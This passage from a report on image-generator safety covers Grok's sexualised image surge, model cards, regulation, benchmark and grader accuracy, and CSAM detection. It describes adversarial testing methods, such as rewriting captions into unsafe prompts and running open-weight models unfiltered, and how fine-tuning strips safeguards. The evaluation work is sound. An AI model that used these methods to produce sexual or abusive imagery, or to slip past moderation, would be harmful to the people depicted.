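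| 95% | 95% | 95% | 3.0 million |
| 100% | 90.5% | 95% | 3.3 million |

The outer rows are the extremes if the tool performed as well on the sample as it did when CCDH measured its F1 score. Separate precision and recall figures would have allowed a correction.

The estimate for children has a proportionally wider margin of error because it rests on 101 images. It may also be too low. The researchers counted only people who were clearly under 18, which probably excluded some older teenagers, and they took steps to avoid viewing CSAM.

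The definition of "sexualised" affects the main total of three million most, because it covers ordinary holiday photographs in swimsuits and the swimwear catalogue pictures that Google's filters were accused of blocking. CCDH's table does not separate such pictures from more explicit ones. CCDH also did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, so it can't tell how many images showed real people, how many of those people had consented, or how many originals were already sexualised. The total is therefore not an estimate of non-consensual intimate imagery.

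Two other counts used different definitions. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts over several days, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. Those figures imply a total of about 4.4 million posts, close to CCDH's 4.6 million. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. The shares in the three counts range from 41% to 65%.

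In January Musk denied knowing of any "naked underage images" made by Grok, according to *SpaceX Warns That Grok’s NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026). His denial doesn't contradict CCDH's estimate, which includes images of children in swimwear or underwear. Some critics of xAI have overstated the estimate. Vergnolle writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, but 23,000 is the middle of CCDH's range, and CCDH's definition is broader than the legal one.

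### Counting real images instead of testing prompts

CCDH examined pictures that Grok had already published, whereas OpenAI's image tests use prompts meant to draw out violating output and measure how often the safeguards fail. CCDH's 65% is a share of images made in ordinary use, so it can't be compared with the 1.09% of adversarial prompts that got a violating image past the safeguards on Images 2.5 Sunburst.

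The number of such pictures produced reflects how many people want them and how easy the product makes it to get them. A fixed set of prompts gives the same result whether a hundred people or a million use the edit button. It also misses any kind of request the testers didn't think of, which a sample of real images can include.

A sample of outputs contains no refusals, so it can't show how often Grok refused to make sexualised pictures. CCDH would have reported the same 65% whether Grok had produced the three million pictures from three million requests or from 30 million, refusing nine out of ten. The sample also can't show how often Grok refused acceptable requests, because those refusals left no pictures to count.

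If users had made three million forbidden sexual requests to a system with Sunburst's 0.52% failure rate on sexual prompts, about 16,000 violating images would still have got through. The comparison is loose, because Sunburst's rate may come from a single failure and many swimwear edits might not break OpenAI's policy. Still, an edit button that brings in ten times as many forbidden requests can cancel out a tenfold improvement in the filters.

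Sampling also requires access to the images. Grok's pictures on X were public, so CCDH could sample them without xAI's help. Outsiders can't sample pictures made in private ChatGPT conversations, or those made in Grok's own app and never posted. Rare violations require large samples. In a sample of 1,000 images, CCDH would have expected to find only about five sexualised images of children.

CCDH's sample ends on January 8, the day before X introduced its first restriction. A second sample of the same size from late January, labelled the same way, would have shown whether the share of sexualised images fell. Multiplying that share by the new total number of images would have shown how the number of sexualised images changed. X could make the same measurement at any time and include refused requests, which outsiders can't see.

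### What xAI's model cards covered

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. It published one that August. Neither the last card before the surge nor the two later ones in the table contain a test of generated images.

| Card | Date | Share of forbidden text requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | November 17, 2025 | 5% to 7% |
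| Grok 4.20 | April 7, 2026 | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | 0.93% |

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), available six weeks before the surge, describes tests using several thousand forbidden requests in six languages. It also describes filters that check requests for subjects including child sexual abuse material, but gives error rates only for the biology and chemistry filters.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the first of the two later cards, states that Grok can create images by calling Grok Imagine. The tests of forbidden chat requests still grade only whether the model helps or refuses. The outside evaluators focused on catastrophic risk.

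The April card also shows how much results depend on the test. xAI added an automated audit, in which another system builds detailed scenarios to pressure the model into misbehaving. Grok 4.1 cooperated with misuse in 33% of the audit's chat scenarios, compared with 19% for Grok 4. Grok 4.1's own card had reported that it answered only 5% to 7% of forbidden requests.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes a separate child-safety test, in which the model complied with 0.00% of requests. That is a good result for written conversations, but it can't show whether an image editor would recognise the age of a person in an uploaded photograph. xAI had also not yet added this model to X or to its consumer apps when it published the card.

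### The rule, the filters and the edit button

xAI's policy may have been part of the problem. In the Grok 4.1 card, the company says its refusals centre on requests with "a clear intent to violate the law". If it applied the same standard to pictures, Grok could edit a stranger's office portrait to show her in a bikini wherever that was legal. The edit could humiliate her without breaking xAI's rules, so better filters would not have stopped it. The changes X announced on January 14 were largely to this rule.

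The images of children are different because X already prohibited CSAM and xAI already had a filter for it, so any that broke the rules were failures of existing safeguards. A filter that checks only the text of the request is a weak defence, since the same words can accompany a picture of an adult or a child. The system has to examine the photograph and the instruction together, as OpenAI does for Images 2.5, and then check the result.

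X's response also relied on punishing users after the fact. Holding people responsible for what they ask for is reasonable, and the threat of suspension may deter some, but the picture may already be public by the time X suspends an account. On January 15, at least a week after Grok made them, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible in posts on X. Scaled up, that would be about 6,700 images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that even after a post was removed, its image could still be opened through a direct link.

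The edit feature let people alter photographs that others had posted, without asking the person shown, and share the result on X. At Sora 2's launch, by contrast, OpenAI blocked videos of real people who had not recorded themselves and given permission. A similar rule on X would have stopped many of the edits without requiring a filter to decide what was sexual. It would also have blocked harmless edits, such as removing a stranger from the background of a holiday picture.

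xAI seems to have had few people to deal with any of this. Vergnolle cites reporting based on internal documents that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. X's owner also had a legal duty to look for such risks before they caused harm. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks that their services create, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. One of them classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

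### Investigations and lawsuits

Regulators have not yet ruled on Grok under the main online safety laws of the EU or the UK. The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act had no outcome by December 3, 2026, according to Vergnolle. It is separate from the case in which the EU fined X €120 million in late 2025, before the surge. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reported that the EU accepted X's proposed remedies in that case in July 2026. Ireland's data protection regulator is also examining how Grok used the personal data of people in the EU, including children.

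The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on January 12 and has since narrowed it, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14. Ofcom had identified that unverified accounts could sometimes reach age-restricted pornography on X, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case on protecting children from harmful content, without making a finding. It is now concentrating on whether X protected people from illegal material, including intimate image abuse and CSAM.

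If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to block the site. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom can't investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act does not cover that form of generation. Ofcom's powers can still apply if someone shares such an image on X. The UK's data protection regulator has opened its own investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

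In the United States, Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January after explicit deepfakes of her appeared on X. New Mexico has sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. The state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children there and that the defendants ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). SpaceX has said it will defend itself "vigorously" in the cases over Grok. In the filing for its stock market listing, it put its Grok-related legal risks at more than €460 million, according to Clubic.

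### New laws on sexual deepfakes

The federal Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The removal requirement was not yet in force during the January surge, and it relies on victims to find the images and report them.

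The Act also covers a much narrower range of images than CCDH counted. It applies to nudity, sexual fluids and sexually explicit conduct, so an ordinary bikini edit would generally fall outside it. The criminal offence concerns publishing an image rather than making one, a distinction that is harder to apply when a chatbot's own account posts the image at a user's request.

The EU has gone further by regulating the tools, and on December 2, 2026 it began to apply new AI Act bans on systems that create non-consensual intimate images or CSAM. The European Commission's original proposal to simplify the Act did not include these bans. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added a version in the spring, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

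The bans cover apps built to undress people and also any AI system that a company puts on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The second rule matters most for a general image generator like Grok Imagine, whose owner can say it has many legitimate uses. Organisations that use an AI system break the law only if they use it for the purpose of making the banned material, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*.

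Bikini edits may be a difficult case here too. Cuatrecasas notes that altering existing material does not count as manipulation if it neither exposes intimate parts further nor changes the nature of any sexual activity shown. Regulators will have to decide how that applies when an edit puts a clothed person in a swimsuit.

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law when it had not finished enforcing the Digital Services Act, which already required X to assess and reduce risks of this kind. But that act regulates large platforms, while the new bans also cover companies that sell an image generator without running a social network. The bans also give developers a reason to test the whole system, because a company would need evidence from tests with real photographs and editing instructions to show that its safety measures were reasonable. xAI's three cards do not provide this evidence.

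## Open-weight image models: public benchmarks and automatic graders

Developers of open-weight image models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone with suitable hardware can download a model, run it in private and alter it. Researchers can therefore run these models themselves with the filters off. They couldn't do that with Grok's image generator, although they could count the pictures Grok posted on X.

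Releasing a model's weights makes the model easier to test but makes its safeguards harder to enforce. OpenAI's filters run on its own servers, where users can't remove them, whereas a filter supplied with a downloaded model works only if the user keeps it. Users can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on pictures they choose, and share the altered version on sites such as CivitAI. A developer that discovers a weakness after release can't withdraw every copy, according to *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), a post by Black Forest Labs, the German company that makes the FLUX image models.

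The hardest safeguards to remove are therefore those built into the model by excluding material from its training data and by later training it not to draw certain content. Researchers measure their effect by turning off the filters and counting the violating outputs. The resulting rate describes the model alone, not a website that runs it behind filters.

### Stable Diffusion's filter and the I2P prompts

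Stable Diffusion, the first widely used open-weight image generator, came out in 2022 with a filter that checked each finished image. Users could run the model without the filter, which was weak even when left on. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested the filter on three collections of labelled images and reported F1 scores of 0.26 to 0.36, where 1 would be perfect. Those collections mix many kinds of harmful content, so the filter's narrow scope may explain part of the result. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) notes from earlier research that many filters concentrate on sexual content and handle violence poorly.

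I2P, a set of human-written prompts from 2023, gave researchers a shared test of what models would draw. HEIM, a broader benchmark, later reused it to measure toxic content. Li and colleagues criticise I2P because nobody checked the quality of its prompts. Any harmless prompt left in the set lowers every model's failure rate without making any model safer. Li and colleagues also found that I2P's prompts were closer in meaning to one another than their own prompts were.

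### T2ISafety

Li and colleagues' T2ISafety benchmark divides toxicity, fairness and privacy into 12 tasks and 44 categories. One toxicity task, sexual content, includes pornography, sexual acts, sexual violence and harassment. Another, violence, includes physical harm, abuse, torture, self-harm and bloody content. Horror and "gross" images belong to a separate task called "disturbing", so an image of a gory monster could reasonably go under either "violence" or "disturbing".

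The prompts come mostly from public collections of what people typed into image and video generators. Three language models sorted them into categories, and the researchers required all three to agree. When people checked a sample of the labels, they agreed with about 94% of them. From the 70,000 remaining prompts, Li and colleagues chose 297 sexual and 297 violent ones for the test.

They also trained their own grader, ImageGuard, on human labels. Ten people labelled 68,000 images, with two judging each image and a third breaking ties. On images held out of training, ImageGuard scored an F1 of 0.930 for sexual content but only 0.737 for violence.

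The table gives the share of images that ImageGuard judged safe for six of the twelve main models.

| Model | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 27.7% | 54.7% |
| Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) | 78.2% | 82.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.7% | 44.2% |
| Playground v2.5 | 83.3% | 46.5% |
| HunyuanDiT | 87.8% | 41.9% |
| PixArt-α | 95.7% | 37.7% |

The twelve models averaged 64% for sexual prompts and 52% for violent ones. The four models that made the least sexual content were all among the five that made the most violent content. One likely reason is that developers removed nude pictures from the training data and left violent pictures in, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

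The same pattern appears in their tests of concept erasing, a family of methods that suppress a subject inside the model. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method ESD raised the share of safe images from 39.1% to 72.7% for sexual prompts, but only from 42.8% to 45.8% for violent ones. The best method, MACE, reached 89.9% for sexual prompts and 76.1% for violent ones. Nudity has a fairly consistent appearance that a method can target, while violence may involve a weapon, a wound, a posture or a burning building.

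Small differences in these results deserve little weight. With 297 prompts, sampling error alone is up to about six percentage points either way. The paper also gives two sets of figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with safe shares of 27.7% and 39.1% for sexual prompts and 54.7% and 42.8% for violent ones. Its text calls PixArt-α especially susceptible to sexual content, but its detailed results rank that model safest of the twelve.

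### News captions turned into unsafe prompts

Giakoumoglou and colleagues published a harsher test in October 2026. They had a language model rewrite captions from a collection of news photographs as requests for sexual content, gore, self-harm, hate speech or harmful stereotypes. They then gave these requests to five open-weight models with the filters off. They wanted to find out what someone with a home computer and no special skill could produce in bulk.

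Eight people judged a sample of 1,500 images, 250 for each type of prompt and 250 for the original captions. Each image received at least four votes on a scale of none, mild, moderate and extreme. In the main results, everything from mild upwards counts as unsafe.

By that standard, 89.2% of the images from gore prompts were violent, and 46.8% were rated extreme. Of the images from sexual prompts, 47.6% were sexual and 6.0% were rated extreme. Of the images from the original captions, 0.8% were sexual and 0.4% were violent, so the rewritten prompts accounted for nearly all the unsafe images.

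Community members fine-tuned two of the five models and marketed them as able to make sexual images. AbsoluteReality is a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Juggernaut-XL is a version of SDXL. The table compares the human judgements with the share of images that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as sexual.

| Model | Violent, by human label | Sexual, by human label | Sexual, flagged by OpenAI's tool |
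|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 94% | 66% | 10.4% |
| AbsoluteReality (altered) | 84% | 54% | 45.8% |
| Juggernaut-XL (altered) | 96% | 50% | 32.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 98% | 36% | 10.4% |
| SDXL | 74% | 32% | 10.6% |

All five models readily produced violent images. Giakoumoglou and colleagues also conclude that the two community-altered models were particularly prone to sexual content, but their evidence is mixed. The moderation tool flagged these models three to four times as often as the others. The human judges, however, found that the unaltered FLUX.1-dev made sexual images most often.

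Both results could be right, because the human judges counted suggestive poses and clothing as mild sexual content, while the tool may react mainly to explicit images. If so, FLUX.1-dev might produce sexual images of any kind more often, while the altered models produce explicit ones more often. Severity ratings for each model would settle the question, but the paper doesn't give them.

The figures from human raters are also rough, because each comes from only 50 images. FLUX.1-dev's lead over the altered models is within sampling error, and so is the rise from 32% for SDXL to 50% for Juggernaut-XL. The study did not test AbsoluteReality's base model, but Li and colleagues found it the least safe of their twelve models on sexual prompts, so AbsoluteReality may have partly inherited its tendency to produce unsafe images.

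Models that produce violent images at similar rates can differ widely in how realistic their harmful images look. The judges rated 30.9% of FLUX.1-dev's harmful images as clearly realistic, compared with 1.7% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which had the highest rate of violence. FLUX.1-dev is therefore the greater concern for faked news photographs, even though its violence score is slightly lower.

SDXL, which both studies tested, produced unsafe images for 17.5% of violent prompts in T2ISafety and 74% in the October study. T2ISafety used prompts that people had actually written and an automatic grader, while the October study used prompts for extreme gore and counted even mild violence as unsafe.

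### Moderation tools on the same images

Giakoumoglou and colleagues used the human labels to check three moderation tools. Each tool flagged an image if it scored above 0.5.

| Tool | Sexual: precision | Sexual: recall | Violence: precision | Violence: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 98.2% | 30.4% | 93.4% | 68.6% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 64.7% | 70.7% | 93.7% | 63.4% |
| ShieldGemma 2 (Google) | 10.0% | 20.1% | 59.3% | 37.2% |

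OpenAI's tool was almost always right when it flagged an image as sexual, but it flagged only three in ten of the images that people considered sexual. That share rises to 44.4% if mild images count as safe.

The tool still agreed with the human verdict on about 91% of all 1,500 images, because most of them weren't sexual and it correctly didn't flag those. Overall agreement can therefore be high even when recall is very low. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* used the same tool to compare seven image generators because it agreed with human labels more often than the alternatives. Higher agreement is a sensible reason to prefer one grader to another, but it doesn't guarantee that the grader finds most of the violating images.

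The researchers call these results a fundamental gap in moderation. OpenAI's tool gives a randomly chosen sexual image a higher score than a randomly chosen non-sexual one 92% of the time, so much of its problem seems to be a threshold set too high.

ShieldGemma 2 did no better than chance on sexual images by the same measure, and changing the threshold would not fix this. The result is strange for a tool trained to detect such images, and it differs greatly from Google's own result.

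### How Google tested ShieldGemma 2

ShieldGemma 2 is an open-weight grader for images that Google released in 2025. It is a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The user supplies an image and a written policy and asks whether the image breaks the policy. The score is roughly the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", and the user chooses the threshold for flagging an image.

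NudeNet, an older open-source nudity classifier that safeguard papers such as *InGuard* (2026) still cite, looks for exposed bodies. It can flag a museum nude that a policy allows and miss a sexual act between mostly dressed people, and it does not detect violence. A vision-language grader can in principle apply a policy's exceptions, but its answer then depends on how it interprets the policy's wording.

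Google tested ShieldGemma 2 on about 500 synthetic images for each of three policies. The *ShieldGemma model card* reports that 39% of the images in the sexual set and 32% in the violence set broke the policy. Recall for violence was therefore measured on about 160 images.

| Grader | Sexual: precision | Sexual: recall | Violence: precision | Violence: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 87.6% | 89.7% | 80.3% | 90.4% |
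| GPT-4o mini | 68.3% | 97.7% | 40.2% | 100% |

ShieldGemma 2 had an advantage in this comparison. Its training images came partly from the same kind of in-house process as the test images, according to Google's technical report, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025). Another Google model, Gemini, generated the training labels, so ShieldGemma 2 learned to apply the policy as Gemini did, including any mistakes.

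Google also tested the graders on UnsafeBench, a public collection of real and generated images, after relabelling the relevant images under its own policies. On this outside set, ShieldGemma 2's F1 for sexual content was 64.2%, down from 88.6%, though the model still beat the other graders. So few images counted as violent after relabelling that, for violence, Google reported only how often each grader did not flag acceptable images.

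The October study again used different images, and it defined sexual content more broadly than Google's policy, which covers only explicit or graphic acts. A narrower policy would explain low recall but not precision of 10%, which means that nine in ten of the images ShieldGemma 2 flagged as sexual were not sexual at all in the judges' view. The way the researchers ran the tool may partly explain the low precision, since Google warns that it is "highly sensitive" to how the user describes the policy.

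### Why violence is harder to label

The main difficulty for graders is judging the degree and purpose of violence, whereas a graphic sexual act is usually easier to recognise. The relabelling of UnsafeBench showed that the original annotators had marked many pictures as violent that Google's policy allowed. That policy forbids "shocking, sensational, or gratuitous violence", with examples such as "excessive blood and gore". OpenAI's rules on violent images also require graders to judge degree and purpose.

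Graders that ignore these qualifications flag too many images. Only 40.2% of the images GPT-4o mini flagged for violence in Google's test broke the policy, probably because it treated most depictions of violence as forbidden.

Violence isn't always hard to label, though. In the October study, people agreed about as well on violence as on sexual content, with scores of 0.85 for both on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's tool had much better recall for violence. The gore prompts were requests for extreme images, and the judges only had to decide whether violence was present and how graphic it was. Labeling is difficult when images are borderline or policies make exceptions.

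A severity scale handles borderline images better than a yes-or-no label. In *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026), a study of a new safeguard, people rated sexual explicitness from 1 (none) to 5 (explicit sexual content). The average of three people's ratings had a reliability of 0.888 out of 1, which implies about 0.73 for a single person's ratings, so even a fairly clear scale benefits from several raters.

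### How grader errors change a failure rate

An automatic grader misses some violating images and wrongly flags some acceptable ones. The failure rate it reports is:

**measured rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate**

The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable images that the grader flags. Google doesn't publish it for its own test set, but it can be calculated from the other figures. For violence, it is about 10.4% for ShieldGemma 2 and 70% for GPT-4o mini. The table applies these error rates to four hypothetical image generators.

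| True share of violent images | Measured with ShieldGemma 2 | Measured with GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.2% | 70.3% |
| 2% | 12.0% | 70.6% |
| 32% | 36.0% | 79.6% |
| 90% | 82.4% | 97.0% |

ShieldGemma 2 is reasonably accurate when about a third of the images are violent, as in Google's test. If only 2% of a generator's images were violent, ShieldGemma 2 would flag 12%, and nearly all of those flags would be false alarms. If the developer halved the true rate, the measured rate would fall by less than one percentage point. For a model that produced violent images as often as those in the October study, the measured rate would be too low.

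Repeated grading, as for Images 2.0, doesn't remove errors like these, but a tester who knows the error rates can correct the result:

**true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)**

This recovers the 2% from a measured 12.0%, but only if the error rates are accurate for the images being tested. On UnsafeBench, ShieldGemma 2's false-alarm rate for violence was 4.1%. With that rate and the same recall, a measured 12.0% would mean a true rate of about 9%. Testers therefore need to check a sample of their own images by hand rather than rely on the error rates in a model card.

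Grader errors can also change how models rank. In the October study, OpenAI's tool flagged 45.8% of AbsoluteReality's images from sexual prompts, and people judged 54% of a sample to be sexual. For FLUX.1-dev, the figures were 10.4% and 66%. If the samples are representative, the tool found roughly 85% of AbsoluteReality's sexual images and 16% of FLUX.1-dev's. A benchmark that used only the tool would have ranked FLUX.1-dev level with the safest models, although it ranked last based on human judgments.

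### What developers publish about their own tests

Black Forest Labs had an outside company, Cinder, test five FLUX.2 models for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material before releasing them. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, some with uploaded photographs, and people labelled the outputs. For NCII, the labellers considered whether the picture showed someone undressed and whether the person was still identifiable, which is much closer to the harm than a nudity score.

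Black Forest Labs reports that its models had less than a tenth as many "vulnerabilities" as other popular open-weight models, and that training against misuse had reduced its models' vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% from earlier versions. The company gives no absolute rates, so these figures have the same limits as Google's comparisons. The reductions also vary widely, leaving between 2% and 23% of the original failures.

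Black Forest Labs did not report a test for violence, the category in which all five models in the October study did worst. It does filter gore on its hosted service, where developers can adjust the setting, according to its model card, *FLUX.2 dev*. The downloadable version comes with filters for "not safe for work" content, and its licence requires users to run filters or review images by hand. The company may contact users at random to check that they comply, but only those it knows about.

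The smallest FLUX.2 models don't have even that condition, because the company released them under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets people use and alter the files freely. For one of them, a base version, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* describes the same kind of outside tests for NCII and CSAM before release. The company found the fewest vulnerabilities in its small models, which is reassuring because it expects people to run these the most on their own computers.

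Cinder's tests did not measure how well the safeguards survive fine-tuning. Black Forest Labs expects removing them to take more skill, data and computing power than with other models. That is plausible if the model was trained on little sexual material, but tests of the unaltered model cannot confirm it. A tester could fine-tune several models by the same amount and compare their failure rates before and after. For an open-weight model, that result would be at least as useful as the score at release.

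Test results also go out of date quickly. Black Forest Labs' *Responsible AI Development Policy* commits the company to evaluating its models for unsafe output, but the FLUX.2 results don't apply to the company's next generation of models. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced a new small model in October, again with a base version for fine-tuning. In November, the Chinese company MiniMax released an image model that also edits existing pictures, as reported in TechNode's *MiniMax releases H3-Image weights, says model can generate 4K images* (2026). Two weeks later, Nvidia released a model for non-commercial research, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026). The October study included none of these models, so its failure rates describe an older generation that people can still download.

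## Sexual content involving minors: measuring what testers may not produce

Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured how often open-weight models draw gore by prompting them for it and having people label the images. Testers cannot freely repeat that experiment for CSAM because making or keeping it is a crime in most countries. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that the UK's ban already covers images made with AI.

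To score Sora 2 and Images 2.0, OpenAI first produced a set of violating material. The ban rules out this approach for sexual content involving minors.

Lord Hanson, the minister responsible for the UK law, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested whether an AI model could produce CSAM. He argued that developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed.

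### What developers test instead

One substitute is matching, in which software computes a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image, called a hash, and compares it with the fingerprints of known CSAM. For Sora, OpenAI used a matching tool from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse. OpenAI rejected confirmed matches and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States. NCMEC also supplies lists of known material, including AI-generated CSAM, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*. A developer can check that the matching software works by adding the fingerprints of harmless pictures to a trial list.

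Matching can't recognise an image that a model has just made, and the amount of new material is growing fast. The UK government reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The reported increase of 26,385% implies that it identified 13 the year before.

Developers use classifiers to detect new material. OpenAI, for example, has run Thorn's CSAM classifier on uploads to its products. A developer can also split the problem into two parts that are legal to test. It can test an age classifier on ordinary pictures of children and adults and a sexual-content classifier on pictures of adults.

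Thorn also helped lead Safety by Design, an initiative under which OpenAI and other companies made child safety commitments in 2024. OpenAI promised to remove CSAM from its training data, to stress-test models repeatedly during development, and to release them only after evaluating them for child safety. Thorn sells red teaming focused on child sexual abuse and the different types of offender, and it helps clients plan for the wellbeing of the staff who do the work.

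OpenAI says its red teaming of Sora followed Thorn's recommendations and complied with legal restrictions. The Sora system card gives no results from that work, so readers can't tell how often the testers found a weakness.

### Sora's age classifier

The card does give detailed results for a classifier that predicts whether an image shows someone under 18. If an uploaded image showed a real child, Sora refused to animate it. If a written request involved a child, Sora applied stricter limits on sexual, violent and self-harm content. When the classifier missed a child, the other checks therefore still applied, but with the limits meant for adults.

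OpenAI tested the classifier on 4,974 images. It wanted the classifier to flag realistic children but not fictitious ones, such as cartoon characters, which its policy allowed in non-sexual videos. The third column below comes from OpenAI's counts, and the last column comes from the accuracy figures published beside them.

| Image shows | Flagged as a child | Correct, by the counts | Accuracy in the card |
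|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,555 of 1,589 | 97.86% | 97.86% |
| Realistic adult | 36 of 1,370 | 97.37% | 99.28% |
| Fictitious adult | 7 of 965 | 99.27% | 97.37% |
| Fictitious child | 323 of 1,050 | 69.24% | 69.24% |

OpenAI seems to have swapped the two figures for adults. The card gives 97.37% for fictitious adults, but the classifier was right about 958 of the 965, or 99.27%. The mistake makes the classifier look more accurate on photographs of real adults than it was. The classifier wrongly flagged 2.6% of them, more than three times the 0.7% that the printed figure implies.

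Recall was 97.86%, since the classifier missed 34 of the 1,589 images of realistic children. Precision was 80.95%, because only 1,555 of the 1,921 flagged images showed realistic children. Nearly nine in ten of the false alarms showed fictitious children. Without those images, precision would have been 97.3%.

The classifier wrongly flagged about three in ten images of cartoon children, a nuisance for illustrators who wanted to animate them. OpenAI described its approach as cautious, and mistaking a drawing for a photograph does less harm than the reverse. But the classifier was designed to allow drawings of children, so Sora relied on its other classifiers to block sexualised ones.

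OpenAI's addendum on GPT-4o image generation reports almost the same results for detecting photorealistic children, with precision of 0.80 and recall of 0.97. Adding more images of cartoon children to either test would have lowered its precision, so the similar results don't show that the two classifiers were equally good.

The Sora results also aren't broken down by age. A classifier might recognise every six-year-old, miss many 17-year-olds, and still have high overall recall if the test contained few older teenagers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of sexualised images of children made with Grok probably missed some older teenagers too.

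OpenAI acknowledged in the Sora card that age classifiers can underestimate the ages of people from some racial groups, but it did not publish scores by race. Two years later, it published such scores for a different classifier.

### A classifier trained on real cases

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that estimates directly whether an image is CSAM. OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations it has vetted. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI describes it as the first widely available classifier with a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated. That signal could help investigators determine whether an image shows a real child in danger.

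*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on images from past cases, which it could use under controlled access through a partnership with NCMEC. This avoids the main legal obstacle, because nobody had to make new abusive images for the test, but outsiders can't simply download the test set and check the results.

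The card also covers how OpenAI handled the data and removed duplicates. Abuse images often circulate in many slightly altered copies. If one copy is in the training data and another is in the test set, the classifier can score well by recognising an image it was trained on.

OpenAI evaluated the classifier offline and online. An offline test uses stored images with known labels, so the tester can calculate recall. An online test uses images that people upload, so it better reflects everyday performance. But testers can't estimate how many abusive images the classifier missed online unless people also review a sample of the images it passed.

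The most worrying published result is that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. It missed about 38.7% of these images, two and a half to four times the share it missed for the other groups.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. A rate of 61.3% requires at least 31 images, of which the classifier would have caught 19. Even with only 31, sampling error would put the true rate no higher than about 78%. This assumes the images are independent, and several pictures of the same child would make the result less certain.

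The cause is harder to identify. The training data may have contained too few images of Black children, or the images in that group may have been harder to classify for another reason, such as poor lighting. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the labels may hide part of the pattern. They also note that OpenAI depends on data from other organisations. A classifier trained on the UK's police database of abuse images would probably perform differently.

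Rodriguez and colleagues still praise OpenAI for publishing the gap, and they expect it to investigate the causes and show improvement. Other developers of CSAM classifiers don't publish model cards, so a platform choosing between tools can't know whether another tool would protect Black children better. Publishing an unflattering result risks more criticism than publishing nothing, so the other developers have a reason not to publish.

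### Why precision falls when the material is rare

How far a classifier's precision falls in everyday use depends on the base rate, the share of all images that are actually abusive:

**precision = base rate × recall ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)**

If a CSAM classifier performed as well as Sora's age classifier did on real people, it would catch 97.86% of abusive images and wrongly flag 2.63% of the others. The table shows the results it would produce on a million uploads at three hypothetical base rates.

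| Share of uploads that are abusive | Abusive images caught | Other images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 489,301 | 13,139 | 97.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,786 | 26,015 | 27.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98 | 26,275 | 0.4% |

In the last row, reviewers would have to look at about 270 flagged images to find each abusive one, and the rest might include family beach photos.

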